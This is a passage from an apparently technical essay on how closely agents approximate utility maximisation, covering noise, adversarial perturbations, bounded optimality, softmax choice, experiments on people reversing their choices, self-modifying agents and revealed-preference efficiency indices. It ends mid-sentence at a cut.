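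An agent can also gain a guarantee by adding noise to each of its readings before it acts. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If an adversary shifts a reading by σ/10, the total variation distance between the noisy readings with and without the shift is only about 0.04, so the agent's action probabilities can't differ by more than that. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the corrected bound then limits the loss in total discounted reward to about 8 out of a possible 20. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses this kind of smoothing to guarantee a minimum level of performance. The drawback is that the noise makes the agent's readings less accurate even when nobody interferes.

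In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect by rounding each input to one of a few values. A false reading then has no effect unless it rounds to a different value than the true reading. When they trained a network to predict a walking robot's actions, coarser rounding gave more protection against attacks but made predictions slightly worse without them.

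### Slips in action

An agent may perceive its environment perfectly and still make errors when it acts. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the worst case, in which an adversary adds a limited disturbance to each action. If the errors are random instead, we can calculate exactly how they change what the agent should do.

Suppose an agent sets n switches, each to +1 or −1. Each switch then has an independent probability ε of being faulty, and a fair coin toss decides the position of each faulty switch. If the agent set switch i to xᵢ, the average position of that switch is (1 − ε)xᵢ, because the coin toss averages zero. Since the faults and coin tosses are independent, the average product of k different switches is the product of their averages, so noise multiplies the product the agent chose by (1 − ε)^k on average.

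We can write any utility function u on the switches as a weighted sum of such products, with one weight c_S for each set S of switches. For example, if the agent gets 1 when two switches are both at +1 and 0 otherwise, then u = ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂). In general, the expected utility of choosing the positions x is

ū(x) = Σ c_S · (1 − ε)^|S| · (product of the switches in S),

where |S| is the number of switches in S. An agent that wants to maximise u in this noisy world should therefore choose the positions that maximise ū, a smoothed version of u in which terms that depend on many switches count for less. In the two-switch example with ε = 0.1, setting both to +1 is worth ¼(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.9025, which is the chance that both end up at +1.

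At the same noise level, a term that depends on a single switch keeps 0.9 of its size. The parity of 15 switches is the product of their values. It is +1 if an even number of them are at −1, and −1 otherwise. Because all 15 switches enter the product, parity keeps only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 of its size. The agent gets the single switch right 95% of the time and the parity right 60% of the time.

Suppose the agent can choose between two jobs. One pays 0.5 if a single switch ends up right and −0.5 if it ends up wrong. The other pays 1 if the parity of 15 switches is right and −1 if it is wrong. Without noise, the parity job is worth twice as much. With ε = 0.1, the parity job is worth 0.21 and the single-switch job is worth 0.45, so the agent should take the single-switch job. An observer who didn't know about the noise might conclude that the agent preferred the smaller prize.

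This gives Panickssery a better argument than the claim that agents with delicate preferences fulfil them poorly. A capable maximiser that anticipates its own errors will act as if it cared less about delicate arrangements, so its choices will depend on them less often. But noise doesn't remove the preference. If the agent cares only about parity, noise shrinks the value of every option in the same proportion, so its ranking of the options stays the same.

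The errors must also be independent. If a power cut resets all 15 switches at once with probability ε, the average of every product shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ε, so parity is no more fragile than a single switch.

*Noise stability* measures how little random slips change an outcome. *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) defines it as the correlation between a function's values before and after noise, when the original positions are random. At ε = 0.1, it is 0.9 for a single switch and about 0.21 for the parity of 15 switches. For any fixed ε above zero, the stability of parity falls towards zero as the number of switches grows. *Finitary Boolean functions* (2019) calls a sequence of functions noise-sensitive if, as here, the values before and after noise approach independence.

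A majority vote over many switches has a stability of about 0.71 at this noise level. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes a theorem that, in the limit, no balanced function is more stable if every switch has only a small influence on the result. A function that depends on a single switch is more stable than the majority vote because that switch has all the influence.

However, this ranking assumes that the switches start in random positions, whereas an agent chooses their positions. If it needs a majority of 15 switches to be at +1, it will set them all to +1, and noise will spoil the result less than once in a million attempts. If the result depends on a single switch, noise will spoil it one time in 20. So the majority function, though less stable on average, can be much safer for an agent that can set more switches than it needs.

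### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Here is how the three goals fare when the agent starts with all 15 switches at +1 and either the random noise above or an adversary acts on the switches.

| What has to come out right | Success with random noise, ε = 0.1 | Success if an adversary flips one switch |
|---|---|---|
| One particular switch | 95% | 0% |
| The parity of all 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A majority of the 15 | Over 99.9999% | 100% |

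Random noise flips 0.75 switches on average, which is not many fewer than the adversary flips, but the adversary chooses which switch to flip. A worst-case test therefore can't distinguish the single switch from the parity, although the single switch is far more reliable in ordinary use.

The difference between the effects of adversarial and random noise grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a program adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels and acts on the total. An adversary that can change each pixel by up to ε can shift the total by 10,000ε by changing them all in the same direction. Random changes of up to ε mostly cancel, so the typical shift is about 58ε. This helps explain why HalfCheetah lost 12% of its score to random noise and all of it to the worst attack, although the limit on each input was the same.

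Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, found the same contrast on a map where an agent has to reach a pot of gold while avoiding bombs. A standard agent scored about the same without noise (4.08) as with random errors in its position (4.34), but it scored −20.75 against an attacker that searched for the most damaging errors.

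They also tested a cautious agent, which keeps track of every place where it might be and picks the action with the best worst-case value across all of them. On the same map, it scored 3.67 without an attacker and 1.98 against an attacker designed for its rule. It did much worse on a version of the map divided into 5 by 5 squares, where a reading could be wrong by a whole square rather than a quarter of one. Even with no attacker, it avoided the bomb so cautiously that in about 70% of runs it wandered until the limit of 1,000 steps. It averaged −687, while a standard agent averaged about 7.

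Enlarging the set of allowed errors can completely change the result of a worst-case test. An average-case test depends instead on how probable each error is, which may be hard to estimate for rare errors, including the most harmful ones.

Panickssery's argument starts from the errors real agents make in perception and computation, most of which nobody chooses in order to do harm. For such errors, the average loss is a better measure of approximate maximisation than the worst loss, because an expected utility maximiser also weights each outcome by its probability. It has no reason to give up a large, likely gain to avoid a small, very unlikely loss. But when an agent plays Go against an opponent trained to find its mistakes, its worst errors are no longer rare, and its average loss may be close to its worst.

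## Limited computation and imprecise choice

A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would always find the best move, but even with perfect sensors it would run out of time on its first move and lose. No program can do the calculation in time, so comparing a program with exact maximisation measures the speed of the computer as well as the quality of the program.

### The best program for a given machine

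Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare an agent with the best program that its machine can run. A perfectly rational agent, in their terms, responds to its observations in whatever way has the highest expected utility, even if no machine could work out the response in time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l that maximises

V(l, M, E),

the expected utility of running l on machine M in the environments E. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score at tournament chess, even though nobody knows which.

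An agent could instead decide, before each choice, how long to think about it. But that decision takes time too, and is often harder than the original one. Bounded optimality avoids the problem because the designer picks one program for all the choices the agent will face.

The best program can be one whose choices flip. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that must send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several rules for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. It runs them in a fixed order and, when time is up, acts on the most accurate rule that has finished. In their numerical example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and time is equally likely to run out at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the machine runs the two-second rule and then the five-second rule, it acts on the quick answer between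 2 and 7 seconds and on the better one after that. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25,

and no other program built from these rules does better. If the next letter arrives after 6.9 seconds, the machine uses the quick rule's answer. If it arrives after 7.1 seconds, the machine may send the same letter to a different bin. The correct bin hasn't changed, so the extra 0.2 seconds is an irrelevant perturbation.

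In this example, the designer could run the five-second rule alone and still score 0.25. But if the quick rule took one second, running both would score 0.30, and the best program would be one whose answer could depend on timing. In Russell and Subramanian's model of a mail sorter, the best sequence of rules beat the best single rule by about 7% at six letters a minute. The sequence's performance hardly changed when arrival times became more variable, though timing could change its individual choices.

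We can also use the numerical example to separate the faults of a program from the limits of its machine. An agent with instant access to the seven-second rule's answers would score 0.7. A machine that runs only the two-second rule scores 0.16, which is 0.54 less. The best program on this machine scores 0.25, so the machine's slowness accounts for 0.45 of the shortfall and the program's faults account for the remaining 0.09.

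Russell and Subramanian also suggest a looser standard. A program meets this standard if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any program could on the original machine. Here k measures how close the program is to optimal, and unlike the size of a loss, it doesn't depend on the unit of utility.

Any behaviour counts as boundedly optimal if we can choose the machine to fit it. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor is running the best program for a machine that can only twitch. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) describe theories of human behaviour that assume people choose the best strategy within certain limits. When a prediction fails, researchers revise their account of the limits, so the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". Howes and colleagues regard this as a rigorous way to explain behaviour, but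 we can't use it to judge whether people are close to optimal unless we have independent evidence of the limits.

### Paying for precision

Information-theoretic bounded rationality replaces the machine with a price for precision. Let p₀(a) be the probability that an agent would choose option a without thinking. By thinking, it can change these probabilities to p(a), but it pays more the further it departs from p₀. It maximises

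Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p₀(a)].

Here Σ p(a)U(a) is the expected utility, and the other sum, the relative entropy, measures how far p is from p₀. The inverse temperature β is higher when precision is penalised less. According to *Decision, Inference, and Information*, penalties of this kind can represent the effort of deliberating or of departing from a default policy.

To find the best probabilities, define

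p*(a) = p₀(a)e^(βU(a))/Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(a)e^(βU(a)) over all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/β)(log Z + log[p*(a)/p₀(a)]). If we put this into the agent's objective, it becomes

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p*(a)].

Only the relative entropy depends on p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p = p*, so the agent does best by choosing with probabilities p*. When all options start out equally likely, p* is the softmax rule, which makes an option's probability proportional to e^(βU(a)).

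For two options that start out equally likely and have a value gap of Δ, the chance of choosing the worse one is 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)). With β = 10, this gives:

| Value gap | Chance of choosing the worse option | Expected loss | Chance that two independent choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.027 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 0.009% |

When the gap is 0.1, an agent that always chose the better option would gain 0.05 over tossing a coin. But the penalty for the computation this requires is (log 2)/10 ≈ 0.069, so tossing a coin is better overall. The softmax agent does better than both, because it gains 0.023 over the coin toss with a penalty of 0.011. When the gap is 1, always choosing the better option gains 0.5 for the same penalty of 0.069, and the softmax agent makes almost no mistakes.

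The agent's choice probabilities vary smoothly with the values of its options. If a perturbation changes each of two values by at most η, the probabilities change by at most βη/2. If the traveller who values Bangkok at 3/4 follows the softmax rule with β = 10, increasing the ticket's chance of yielding Cardiff from 0.7499 to 0.7501 raises her probability of taking the ticket only from 49.975% to 50.025%.

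If an agent gives different answers half the time when she is offered the same pair of options twice, a different answer after a perturbation doesn't show that the perturbation had any effect. To test such an agent, we have to compare how often she chooses each option with and without the perturbation.

A softmax agent may occasionally pick a very bad option, so it is not strictly an ε-maximiser. However, it could always choose the best option, a*, with certainty by accepting a penalty of (1/β) log[1/p₀(a*)], so its average loss can't exceed that amount. With β = 10, this limit is 0.069 for two options equally likely under p₀ and 0.69 for a thousand.

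The theory's weakness is that it measures the effort of choosing only by the final change in probabilities, however hard the agent had to work to find the better option. By this measure, choosing correctly between two chess moves takes the same effort whether the win is two moves away or twenty.

Random errors can also explain the softmax rule. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues note in *Noise in Cognition* that the same probabilities arise if errors drawn from a Gumbel distribution disturb each option's value and the agent picks whichever option looks best. We therefore can't tell from the choice probabilities alone whether an agent is saving effort or making errors.

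Game theorists use rules of this kind in quantal response models, in which players choose better actions more often and allow for one another's mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player is right about how often the others make mistakes. For example, suppose two climbers each decide whether to attempt a route that needs two people. Each gets 1 if both go and 0 for staying at home, but a climber who goes alone gets −9. If her partner is certain to go, going is worth 1 to her. If he has a 10% chance of staying at home by mistake, going is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is no better than staying at home.

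### How often people reverse their choices

People often answer differently when they face the same choice again. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed the choices of 155 people who saw 47 pairs of gambles four times each. Any two answers a person gave to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people saw 72 pairs twelve times over three days, and their answers matched 76.0% of the time. Showing the pairs in the same order each time made no difference. If people in the first experiment had stable preferences and were never indifferent, they must have picked the gamble they liked less in almost 10% of their choices.

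Reversals are more common when the options are close in value. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people who repeated a choice near their point of indifference gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. A review cited by Sanborn and colleagues found reversals in about 25% of repeated choices between gambles of similar expected value. Some of these reversals reflect a gradual shift towards safer gambles, but more than 14% of repeated choices remained inconsistent after researchers allowed for this.

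The softmax rule predicts more reversals between close options, but it doesn't explain how people choose when one gamble is plainly better. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. In two experiments with pairs like this, people were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. A softmax agent that cares about expected value would be as inconsistent on this pair as on any other pair with a £1 gap. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people may instead use a slightly different utility function each time they choose. If all these functions rank more money above less, people would always choose the better gamble, but their choices would vary in closer cases.

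Practice made people more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to maximising their average winnings. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people became less likely over the four rounds to choose the gamble with the higher expected value. They increasingly chose whichever gamble was less likely to pay the lowest prize.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, seem to have found the opposite. They showed 308 people 15 sets of lotteries five times each, without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of people chose as if they had a consistent ranking of the lotteries, and 40% as if they maximised expected utility. Both figures were nearly double those in the first round.

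The two findings are compatible because Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed each person to have a different utility function, and avoiding the lowest prize can maximise expected utility under some functions. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people could lose £1 or win £1, £3 or £5. If these outcomes have utilities of 0, 100, 101 and 101.01, the gamble less likely to pay the lowest prize has the higher expected utility in every pair they analysed. A person could therefore get better at maximising this odd function while earning less on average. The evidence that people did this is weak, because Spicer and colleagues found no clear trend in how well choices fitted each person's own utility curve.

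Some reversals may be harmless switches between options that people like equally. About a quarter of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants made choices that fitted a single ranking across all 75 decisions, and about half of these people were indifferent between at least two lotteries. But treating every reversal as a sign of indifference would rule out the possibility that some are mistakes. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning that this approach would "probably make indifference all-pervasive".

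### Useful distortions and plain errors

How an agent should deal with noise depends on where the noise enters. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) contrasts "early noise", which blurs the agent's information, with "late noise", which disturbs its response after it has worked out the values correctly. In *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*, Woodford (2019) argues that economists should often model people as responding optimally to blurred information.

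An optimal response to noisy information can look like a bias. Suppose the prizes in a lottery are normally distributed around £20 with a standard deviation of £5, and a player reads each prize with a random error that has the same standard deviation. Her best estimate is halfway between her reading and £20, so on average she estimates a £30 prize at £25. Offered either a 50% chance of this prize or £14 for certain, she takes the £14 about 88% of the time, although the gamble's expected value is £15. No other way of using her readings would earn more on average across all the prizes. With late noise alone, she would usually take the gamble. So even a person's most frequent choice may differ from the one she would make with accurate information.

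Juechems et al. (2020), in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, argue that the ways people distort values and probabilities are close to optimal if noise in their decisions is unavoidable. Suppose a shopper places amounts from £0 to £100 on a mental scale from 0 to 1, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On an even scale, she misjudges which of two amounts £5 apart is larger 24% of the time. If she devotes half the scale to amounts below £20, her error rate falls to 4% for those amounts and rises to 33% for larger ones. This is worthwhile if most of her choices involve small amounts. But when she uses the same scale for gambles, she prefers a certain £15 to a 50% chance of £40, which is worth £20 on average.

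In two studies, Juechems et al. altered the conditions so that a different distortion would earn the most, and people's distortions changed as the theory predicted. This is their most persuasive evidence, because a clever enough theorist might find a use for almost any distortion.

The opposing view is that variable choices are just mistakes. In "true-and-error" models, people have stable preferences but sometimes fail to act on them. Sanborn and colleagues report that people's choices become less predictable when they do another mental task at the same time, and Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people with higher cognitive ability chose more consistently. Both findings fit this view, but they also fit the theory that people economise on mental effort, because thinking is harder for people who are distracted or have lower cognitive ability.

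Sanborn and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the brain estimates probabilities by drawing random samples and so needs randomness to explore different possibilities. They describe an experiment in which people combined several visual clues to choose an answer. By repeating identical trials, the experimenters traced two-thirds of the noise in people's behaviour to randomness in how they combined the clues. Most of the noise therefore arose in thinking rather than in sight or movement, but the experiment doesn't show that the noise is useful. Drawing more samples might improve people's choices, though we would still need to know whether the improvement was worth the time.

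In the two-choice task described in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, every participant earned nearly as much as possible for the amount of information they used, so they probably weren't wasting information. But the result doesn't show that they used the right amount, because someone who ignores almost all the available information can also do as well as possible with the little she uses.

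### Small errors in an agent that can change itself

An agent that can rewrite its own program may turn a small error into a large one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action and the policy it will use at the next step. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that a perfect maximiser loses nothing from this ability, because it never picks a next policy that it expects to do worse.

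Tětek and colleagues begin with an agent whose expected discounted utility at the start is at most ε below the best possible. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. They show that the agent's expected loss from step t onward is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

and that it can come close to this limit. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, where the total loss is at most ε, so δ can't exceed ε/γ^(t−1). It also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is all the utility there is to lose.

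With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, an agent could earn 1 at each of the first 66 steps and then replace itself with a program that earns nothing forever. Measured from the moment of replacement, the loss is 10, the largest possible. Measured from the start, it is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0096, so the agent was within 0.01 of optimal when it began. This matters if its designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make planning easier, but if they do value later payoffs that much less, they have lost almost nothing.

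The losses can grow because the guarantee covers only the agent's position at the start. An agent that loses at most 0.01 on every choice could not choose the useless successor at step 66, because that choice would lose 9. A fixed policy could also pass a check made only at the start and then stop working well after 66 steps. When an agent can replace its policy, checking the original policy gives us little information about the later ones.

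Errors in what the agent knows don't compound in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example, however often it rewrites itself. This is because it never chooses a successor that scores worse on its slightly wrong utility function. The same goes for limited errors in its beliefs about the world or in its discount factor.

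Tětek and colleagues present the growing losses as a worst case. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that nobody can step in to correct it, and that it runs indefinitely. They also assume that changing its policy has no direct effect on the world or on its utility, and that the agent is separate from its environment, unlike a program running on a real computer. They suggest studying agents whose errors are random and usually small, which might deteriorate more slowly.

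### When imprecision counts against an agent

Imprecision is sensible when the effort of preventing mistakes would outweigh the losses from them. For the softmax agent with β = 10, an error rate of 27% is sensible when the value gap is 0.1. When the gap is 1, the same error rate would lose 0.27 per choice, and the agent could avoid nearly all of this loss with extra effort equivalent to 0.058. Someone whose error rate stays at 27% whatever the stakes is therefore not making a sensible trade-off between effort and mistakes.

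To apply this standard, we need evidence of how hard it is for the agent to think that doesn't come from the choices we want to excuse, such as a time limit or the speed of a processor. We can also change the stakes or the time available and see whether the agent's errors change as the theory predicts. If an easy check would prevent a serious mistake and the agent keeps making it, the mistake counts against calling the agent a maximiser.

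Even an agent that uses its resources perfectly may be a poor maximiser. The best possible chess program for an eight-megabyte computer might lose every game to Stockfish on modern hardware, because its moves would be much worse than the best ones available.

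## Measuring how far choices are from exact maximisation

We may find contradictions in a shopper's purchases even if we don't know what she wants or how hard she finds it to think. Economists measure how serious these contradictions are by calculating how large an error, for example in her budget or her beliefs, would be needed to explain everything she bought.

### Afriat's efficiency index

Suppose a loaf of bread costs £2 and a piece of cheese £1, and a shopper spends £8 on three loaves and two pieces of cheese. A week later the two prices have swapped, and she spends £8 on two loaves and three pieces of cheese. We can write the purchases as (3, 2) and (2, 3).

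In the first week, (2, 3) would have cost her £7, so she could have bought it and £1 of extra food. She chose (3, 2) instead, which revealed a strict preference for (3, 2). In the second week, (3, 2) would have cost £7, and she revealed the opposite preference by choosing (2, 3). No utility function that rises with the amount of food can rationalise both purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed a measure for such cases in 1973, the critical cost efficiency index. It counts a purchase as evidence of a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have been cheap enough. Let xᵗ be the bundle she bought at prices pᵗ, let pᵗ·x be the cost of bundle x at those prices, and let c be a fraction between 0 and 1. Her purchase reveals a preference for xᵗ over xˢ at level c if

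pᵗ·xˢ ≤ c(pᵗ·xᵗ),

and a strict preference if the left side is smaller. Her choices are consistent at level c if no chain of these preferences leads from one bundle to another that she strictly prefers to the first. The index is the highest level up to which her choices are consistent.

For our shopper the condition is 7 ≤ 8c. If c is above 7/8, each purchase reveals a strict preference, and these preferences conflict. At 7/8 the preferences are no longer strict, so she may be indifferent. Her index is therefore 7/8.

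Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of overspending. Whatever continuous, increasing utility function our shopper has, in at least one week she could have been equally well off spending about 12.5% less. Under the utility function that fits her best, she could not have saved much more than that in any week.

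This interpretation takes the utility the consumer aimed for each week as given. Suppose a family buys (1, 1) in an ordinary week, when both prices are £1, and (2, 2) in a festive week, when both are £2. Its index is 1, even though it would have spent £8 instead of £10 if it had swapped the two bundles. Polisson and Quah think this is right, because a family may well want a bigger meal at a festival.

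*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) argues that reading the index as wasted income is questionable, and that a person with less stable preferences can get a better score. For example, suppose a second shopper wants only cheese in the first week and only bread in the second, so she buys (0, 8) and then (8, 0). Each bundle would have cost £16 when she bought the other, so her purchases don't conflict and her index is 1. Her tastes have completely reversed, but she looks like someone who always buys whatever is cheaper. The first shopper's tastes may have changed less, from spending three-quarters of her money on bread to spending a quarter, and she may have wasted nothing in either week.

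### Perturbing beliefs, prices or utilities

Afriat's index allows any increasing utility function over bundles, but expected utility theory is stricter. Suppose that instead of bread and cheese, the shopper buys tickets that each pay £1 if a fair coin lands heads, and others that each pay £1 if it lands tails. She buys three heads tickets at £2 each and two tails tickets at £1 each. For the same £8 she could have bought two heads tickets and four tails tickets, which would give her an even chance of £2 or £4 instead of £2 or £3. No expected utility maximiser who likes money would choose the first bundle, so this purchase is a mistake even without the second one.

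Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure how wrong her beliefs would have to be to explain such purchases. They assume a single concave utility function u, which means that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. For each purchase k, they let her act on probabilities μ₁ᵏ and μ₂ᵏ instead of the true ones, μ₁* and μ₂*, as long as

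1/(1 + e) ≤ (μ₁ᵏ/μ₂ᵏ) / (μ₁*/μ₂*) ≤ 1 + e.

The measure is the smallest e for which some u rationalises all her purchases. If e is 0, she is an exact expected utility maximiser.

To calculate e for the purchase of (3, 2), suppose that u is smooth, with slope u′. At her best purchase, the last pound she spends on heads tickets must add as much expected utility as the last pound she spends on tails tickets, so

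μ₁u′(3) / μ₂u′(2) = 2/1.

Because u is concave, u′(3) is at most u′(2), so she must think heads at least twice as likely as tails. The true odds are even, so e is at least 1.

An e of 1 is also enough. Suppose she values money at u(x) = x and thinks heads has a probability of 2/3. A heads ticket is then worth 2/3 to her and costs £2, and a tails ticket is worth 1/3 and costs £1, so every way of spending £8 on tickets is equally good to her, including (3, 2). The second purchase is optimal for the same reason if she now thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. So e = 1 for the two purchases together.

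Echenique and colleagues prove that perturbing prices or utilities gives the same number. We could suppose that she has the right beliefs but misreads the ratio of the two prices by a factor of up to 1 + e, or that her utility from money in one state is temporarily inflated by up to that factor relative to the other. The equation above depends only on the ratios of prices, probabilities and marginal utilities, so a correction to one ratio has the same effect as a correction to another. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she misread the prices or misjudged the coin.

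### Why the two measures disagree

Afriat's index removes contradictions by shrinking the budget, whereas e removes them by changing the relative prices. These examples all use a fair coin and show how much the results can differ.

| Purchases (heads tickets, tails tickets) | Efficiency index | e |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) at prices (2, 1), and (2, 3) at (1, 2) | 0.875 | 1 |
| (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) only | 1 | 1 |
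| (2.01, 2) at prices (2, 1), and (2, 2.01) at (1, 2) | 0.998 | 1 |
| (8, 0) at prices (1.1, 1), and (0, 8) at (1, 1.1) | 0.909 | 0.1 |

Afriat's efficiency index measures whether purchases are consistent with each other, so a single purchase always scores 1, even if it makes no sense given the odds. The buyer in the third row wastes only about a penny each time, so her index is barely below 1, but e is as high as in the first row because she still buys slightly more of the tickets that cost twice as much. The buyer in the last row wastes 80p out of £8.80 each time, but misreading the relative prices by only 10% would be enough to explain her choices.

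Which of the last two buyers is closer to maximisation depends on whether we care about how much a mistake costs or how large a perturbation is needed to explain it. Afriat's index is closer to a measure of the cost, and e is closer to a measure of the perturbation's size.

The two are still connected. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, propose a first-order-condition index, which measures how far the rate at which a buyer would willingly trade one good for another must differ from their relative price. It can be calculated for any increasing utility function with suitably curved indifference curves, or for a narrower class. For concave expected utility, as Echenique and colleagues point out, it equals e/(1 + e), so e = 1 becomes 1/2. De Clippel and Rozen prove that the shortfall of Afriat's index from 1 is never larger than their index. It follows that

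efficiency index ≥ 1/(1 + e).

The last row of the table reaches this limit, since 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. A small e therefore guarantees a high efficiency index, but e can still be large when the index is high.

### Three large experiments

Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to three earlier online experiments, one with 1,182 people in the Netherlands and two with 1,119 and 1,423 people in the United States. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at different relative prices. One account, chosen at random with equal chances, then paid out.

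Only five people were exact expected utility maximisers with a concave utility function. Among the rest, the median e was 2.7 in the Dutch experiment and 2.5 and 2.1 in the two American ones. An e of 2.7 means that, at least once in 25 choices, the person acted as if a fair coin had about a 79% chance of landing on one side.

People whose choices fitted some utility function perfectly, with an efficiency index of 1, varied as much in e as everyone else. Many of them had at least once put more money into the more expensive account, although both accounts were equally likely to pay. The efficiency index and e were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between −0.11 and −0.35. In all three experiments, younger people and people in work were closer to expected utility on average. People who scored higher on cognitive tests were also closer to it.

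These values of e depend heavily on single choices and on the prices the experimenters picked. In one of the American experiments everyone saw the same 25 budgets, and 172 people had the same e, 3.5925. That value came from one budget on which the first account cost about 4.6 times as much as the second. Anyone who put even slightly more into the first account on that budget needed an e of at least 3.59.

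Suppose someone always splits her money so that both accounts would pay the same. A sufficiently cautious expected utility maximiser could do this, so her e is 0. If she mistakenly puts a penny too much into the expensive account on that one budget, her e jumps to 3.59. Echenique and colleagues checked whether such outliers drove their results by dropping each person's one or two worst choices and by averaging the perturbations. This changed the values but not the general pattern of correlations.

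To judge whether an e is large enough to reject expected utility, they assumed that people misread prices at random, by amounts they might plausibly not notice. Under the strictest assumption they tried, they rejected expected utility for 30% of the Dutch participants and for 11% and 21% of the American ones. Allowing for more misreading reduced the number of rejections. The test can show that misreading could account for people's choices, but not that people did misread the prices.

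De Clippel and Rozen also analysed the Dutch experiment. Their index and Afriat's ranked 15% of pairs of people differently by how rational they were. They also found that most of the departure from expected utility came from people not treating the two accounts alike. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay, £30 in the first and £20 in the second is the same gamble as £20 in the first and £30 in the second. Swapping the accounts is therefore an irrelevant perturbation, but many people's choices were inconsistent with ignoring it. However, the experiment never varied the odds, so it was a poor test of expected utility theory's other requirements.

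### Counting swaps

When people choose from short lists instead of budgets, we can use the swaps index of the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, which Echenique and colleagues describe. For a given ranking of the options, we count the available options ranked above the one the person chose, and average this count over all her choices. The index is the lowest average that any ranking gives.

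Suppose a traveller chooses among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam ten times, and picks Cardiff seven times, Bangkok twice and Amsterdam once. The ranking that fits these choices best is Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller passes over one higher-ranked city each time they choose Bangkok and two when they choose Amsterdam. The index is the average number passed over per choice, (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/10 = 0.4.

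The index identifies the ranking that the traveller's choices come closest to following, but it counts passing over a city she likes slightly more the same as passing over one she likes far more. It also doesn't apply directly to budgets, which contain infinitely many possible purchases.

### Differences too small to notice

So far we have explained contradictions by errors that could take any form. Psychologists have long studied one kind of error, which is failing to tell two things apart when they differ too little. The smallest difference a person can detect is called a just-noticeable difference.

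Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, brought this idea into the theory of preference. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's best-known example. A person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups, which go from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. He can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so he is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

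Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. A strict preference is a semiorder if it meets three conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If someone prefers w to x and y to z, she prefers w to z or y to x.
- If someone prefers w to x and x to y, then for any fourth option z she prefers w to z or z to y.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for finitely many options, these conditions hold exactly when there are a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ such that she prefers x to y if and only if

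u(x) > u(y) + δ.

A threshold implies the third condition. If she prefers w to x and x to y, then w is better than y by more than 2δ. If z is not noticeably worse than w, it is at most δ below w, so it is more than δ above y.

Suppose each extra cube of sugar lowers the coffee drinker's utility by 1 and δ is 0.5. He can't distinguish the first cup from any of the next 50, but he prefers it to all later ones. If he never picks a cup when he prefers another on offer, he loses at most 0.5 on each choice, so he is an ε-maximiser with ε = 0.5. But if a waiter repeatedly offers to exchange his cup for the next one, he may accept 400 times and lose 4 in total without noticing that his coffee is getting worse.

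### Testing for a threshold

Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, works out which choices fit a model of this kind. A person may choose x from a menu if

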